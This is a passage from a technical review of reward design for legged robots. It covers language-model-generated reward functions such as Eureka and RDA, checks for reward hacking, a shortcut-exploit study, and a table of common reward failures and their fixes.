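In the simulated Walker task, Singha treats a return of about 110 as proper walking, and credits the method with keeping its agent near that return while other agents reached about 350. If the task kept its standard survival bonus, standing still would earn far more than 110, so this result is weak evidence that the method helps walking robots.

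The formula also has a problem when μ is negative, because dividing by a larger number then raises the score. An action worth −10 scores −2.5 if the denominator is 4, so an untrained robot with negative returns would favor the actions whose values are most uncertain. Estimators can also agree on the value of an exploit once the robot has repeated it often enough. The method roughly doubles or triples the computation needed for training, and its three coefficients still have to be chosen.

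### Having a language model write the reward

Automated reward design uses a task metric to define the objective and searches for reward code that scores well on it. In the best-known system, Eureka (2023), GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and wrote reward functions. In each round, Eureka trained policies with 16 candidate reward functions, then gave GPT-4 statistics for each reward term to help it revise the code. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

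Rewards that scored well in simulation did not always work on real robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), another survey, reports that a real Unitree Go1 trained with a reward from Eureka failed to move (0.0 m/s) when the search used neither randomised physics nor a safety instruction. One successor, DrEureka, also has the language model choose the randomisation ranges, and its policies walked on real robots.

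More recent systems mostly change the search or the feedback. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses a tree search. *RDA* (2026) adds visual analysis of the trained behaviour, because statistics can look fine while the robot behaves oddly. On a humanoid benchmark, another language model scored how well the behaviour matched the instructions, giving RDA 0.70 and a version of Eureka that used only numerical feedback 0.47.

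Published counts of clips and NaN guards in generated reward code are hard to find, but people still supply some of the patches through the prompts. In *RDA*'s tests, the prompt for Eureka specifies that every term should lie between 0 and 1 and that success should earn a large one-time reward. Non-negative terms remove the incentive to end an episode early by falling, but someone still has to choose the size of the success reward. If the other terms add up to 0.5 per step near the goal and success ends the episode, hovering there indefinitely earns a discounted return of 50 at γ = 0.99, so the success reward has to exceed 50.

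For the four-legged Go2, *ROOT* (2026) requires 6 to 12 reward terms, including body orientation, body height, feet air time, contact timing and the sideways spacing of the feet. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), the agent copied terms from public code and tuned them rather than writing new ones, which can carry over patches from that code.

### Checking generated rewards

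LLM-generated rewards fail in familiar ways. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid task in which an agent must find a key and open a door. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so it walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time.

Their system trains briefly, checks for warning signs such as a mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, and prompts the model to fix the code. Average success on this task was 58% with the first version of the code and 98% after revision. Much of the gain probably came from giving the model a list of common mistakes, since success reached 88% with the list but without the specific warnings. The reward-hacking warning also raised false alarms. In a small test on another task, switching it off increased success from 71% to 100%. On two simulated running tasks, revising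 the rewards brought no reliable improvement.

Who writes the evaluator also matters. In the Eureka-style comparison in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built the task environment and its evaluator, wrote the rewards and compared the results. If the model misunderstands the task, it can build the same mistake into both the reward and the evaluator. A metric written separately, as in the earlier review procedure, reduces that risk.

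### When a shortcut appears after the search

A search for a reward function can test candidates only in the environments it includes. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a reward that helps agents explore grid worlds. Each candidate gives the agent four "needs" (for new views, picking up objects, dropping them and opening things) and rewards it for reducing them. Two search methods tried 240 candidates in 1,440 training runs. With the selected reward, all 20 seeds solved the key-and-door task, and success averaged 83% over training.

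Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward and one extra action, which set all four needs to zero without a penalty. Average success fell to 14%, and only 4 of 20 seeds solved the task. Agents with no exploration reward had averaged 29% success on other seeds.

Pressing the button on the first step earns 0.64, the most this reward can give in an episode. After that, the first pickup, drop or door opening earns nothing, so the reward no longer guides the agent towards the key. Limiting the total reward therefore didn't prevent the failure. By the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 8% of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random, but they still acted almost at random.

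Metoyer concludes that a search should include the exploits the designer can foresee. For a robot, these might be a reset that clears the stored distance to the goal, or a state where the path planner fails. The experiment covers one exploit and one small task, but the reasoning also applies to rewards written by language models or by hand.

The study also shows the risk of choosing the best result from only a few runs. The best search score was 0.71 with three seeds per task, but it fell to 0.59 when Metoyer repeated the test with ten new seeds. Eureka-style searches that keep the best of 16 candidates also need to be retested with new seeds.

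### Are the new numbers any better?

One objection to these replacements is that they only move the hand-tuning somewhere else. Somebody still has to choose torque limits, uncertainty coefficients, search metrics and how much to trust the designer. A poor limit can do as much damage as a poor weight. When Chane-Sane and colleagues applied their style limits, including a level body, on all terrain, the real robot's success rate fell from 79% to 34%.

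Replacing reward weights with limits still leaves numbers to tune, but people can often check those numbers. An engineer can compare a torque limit of 3 newton-metres with the motor's data sheet and with a torque log from the real robot. No data sheet gives the right value for a torque weight such as 0.00002, which also depends on every other weight in the reward. Limits on body tilt or foot contacts are harder to check because they express a preference about style.

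The gain from the other two approaches is smaller. Inverse reward design tends to fail by being too cautious, which often does less damage on a real robot than driving into danger. Automated search replaces many weights with one metric, such as distance walked without a fall, which is easier to state and discuss. But the search optimises that metric much harder than a person would, so the metric has to be checked as carefully as the weights used to be.

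Constraints on physical quantities are the best-supported starting point for a team with working reward code, because they have results on a real walking robot. The table lists common symptoms, the usual patch for each, and a replacement worth trying.

| Symptom | Usual patch | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained robot falls at once | Floor clip or larger falling penalty | Non-negative task reward, with physical limits as constraints |
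| Torque or impact spikes in a good gait | Higher penalty weight | Torque or force limit from the hardware's data sheet |
| Robot stands still or refuses an obstacle | Penalty for waiting | Velocity tracking as a constraint |
| Robot paces in front of the goal | Reward only for new best distances | Potential-based shaping along the shortest open path |
| Robot fools a sensor | Penalty for each trick | Reward computed from the simulator's true state |
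| Good behaviour breaks down on new terrain | Extra penalty for that terrain | Training on that terrain; cautious planning where the reward is untested |
| Invalid rewards | Replace them with zero | Repair of the contact model or formula, with a counting guard kept as backup |
| Weights need retuning after every change | More tuning by hand | Automated search with a separate task metric, known exploits and fresh seeds |
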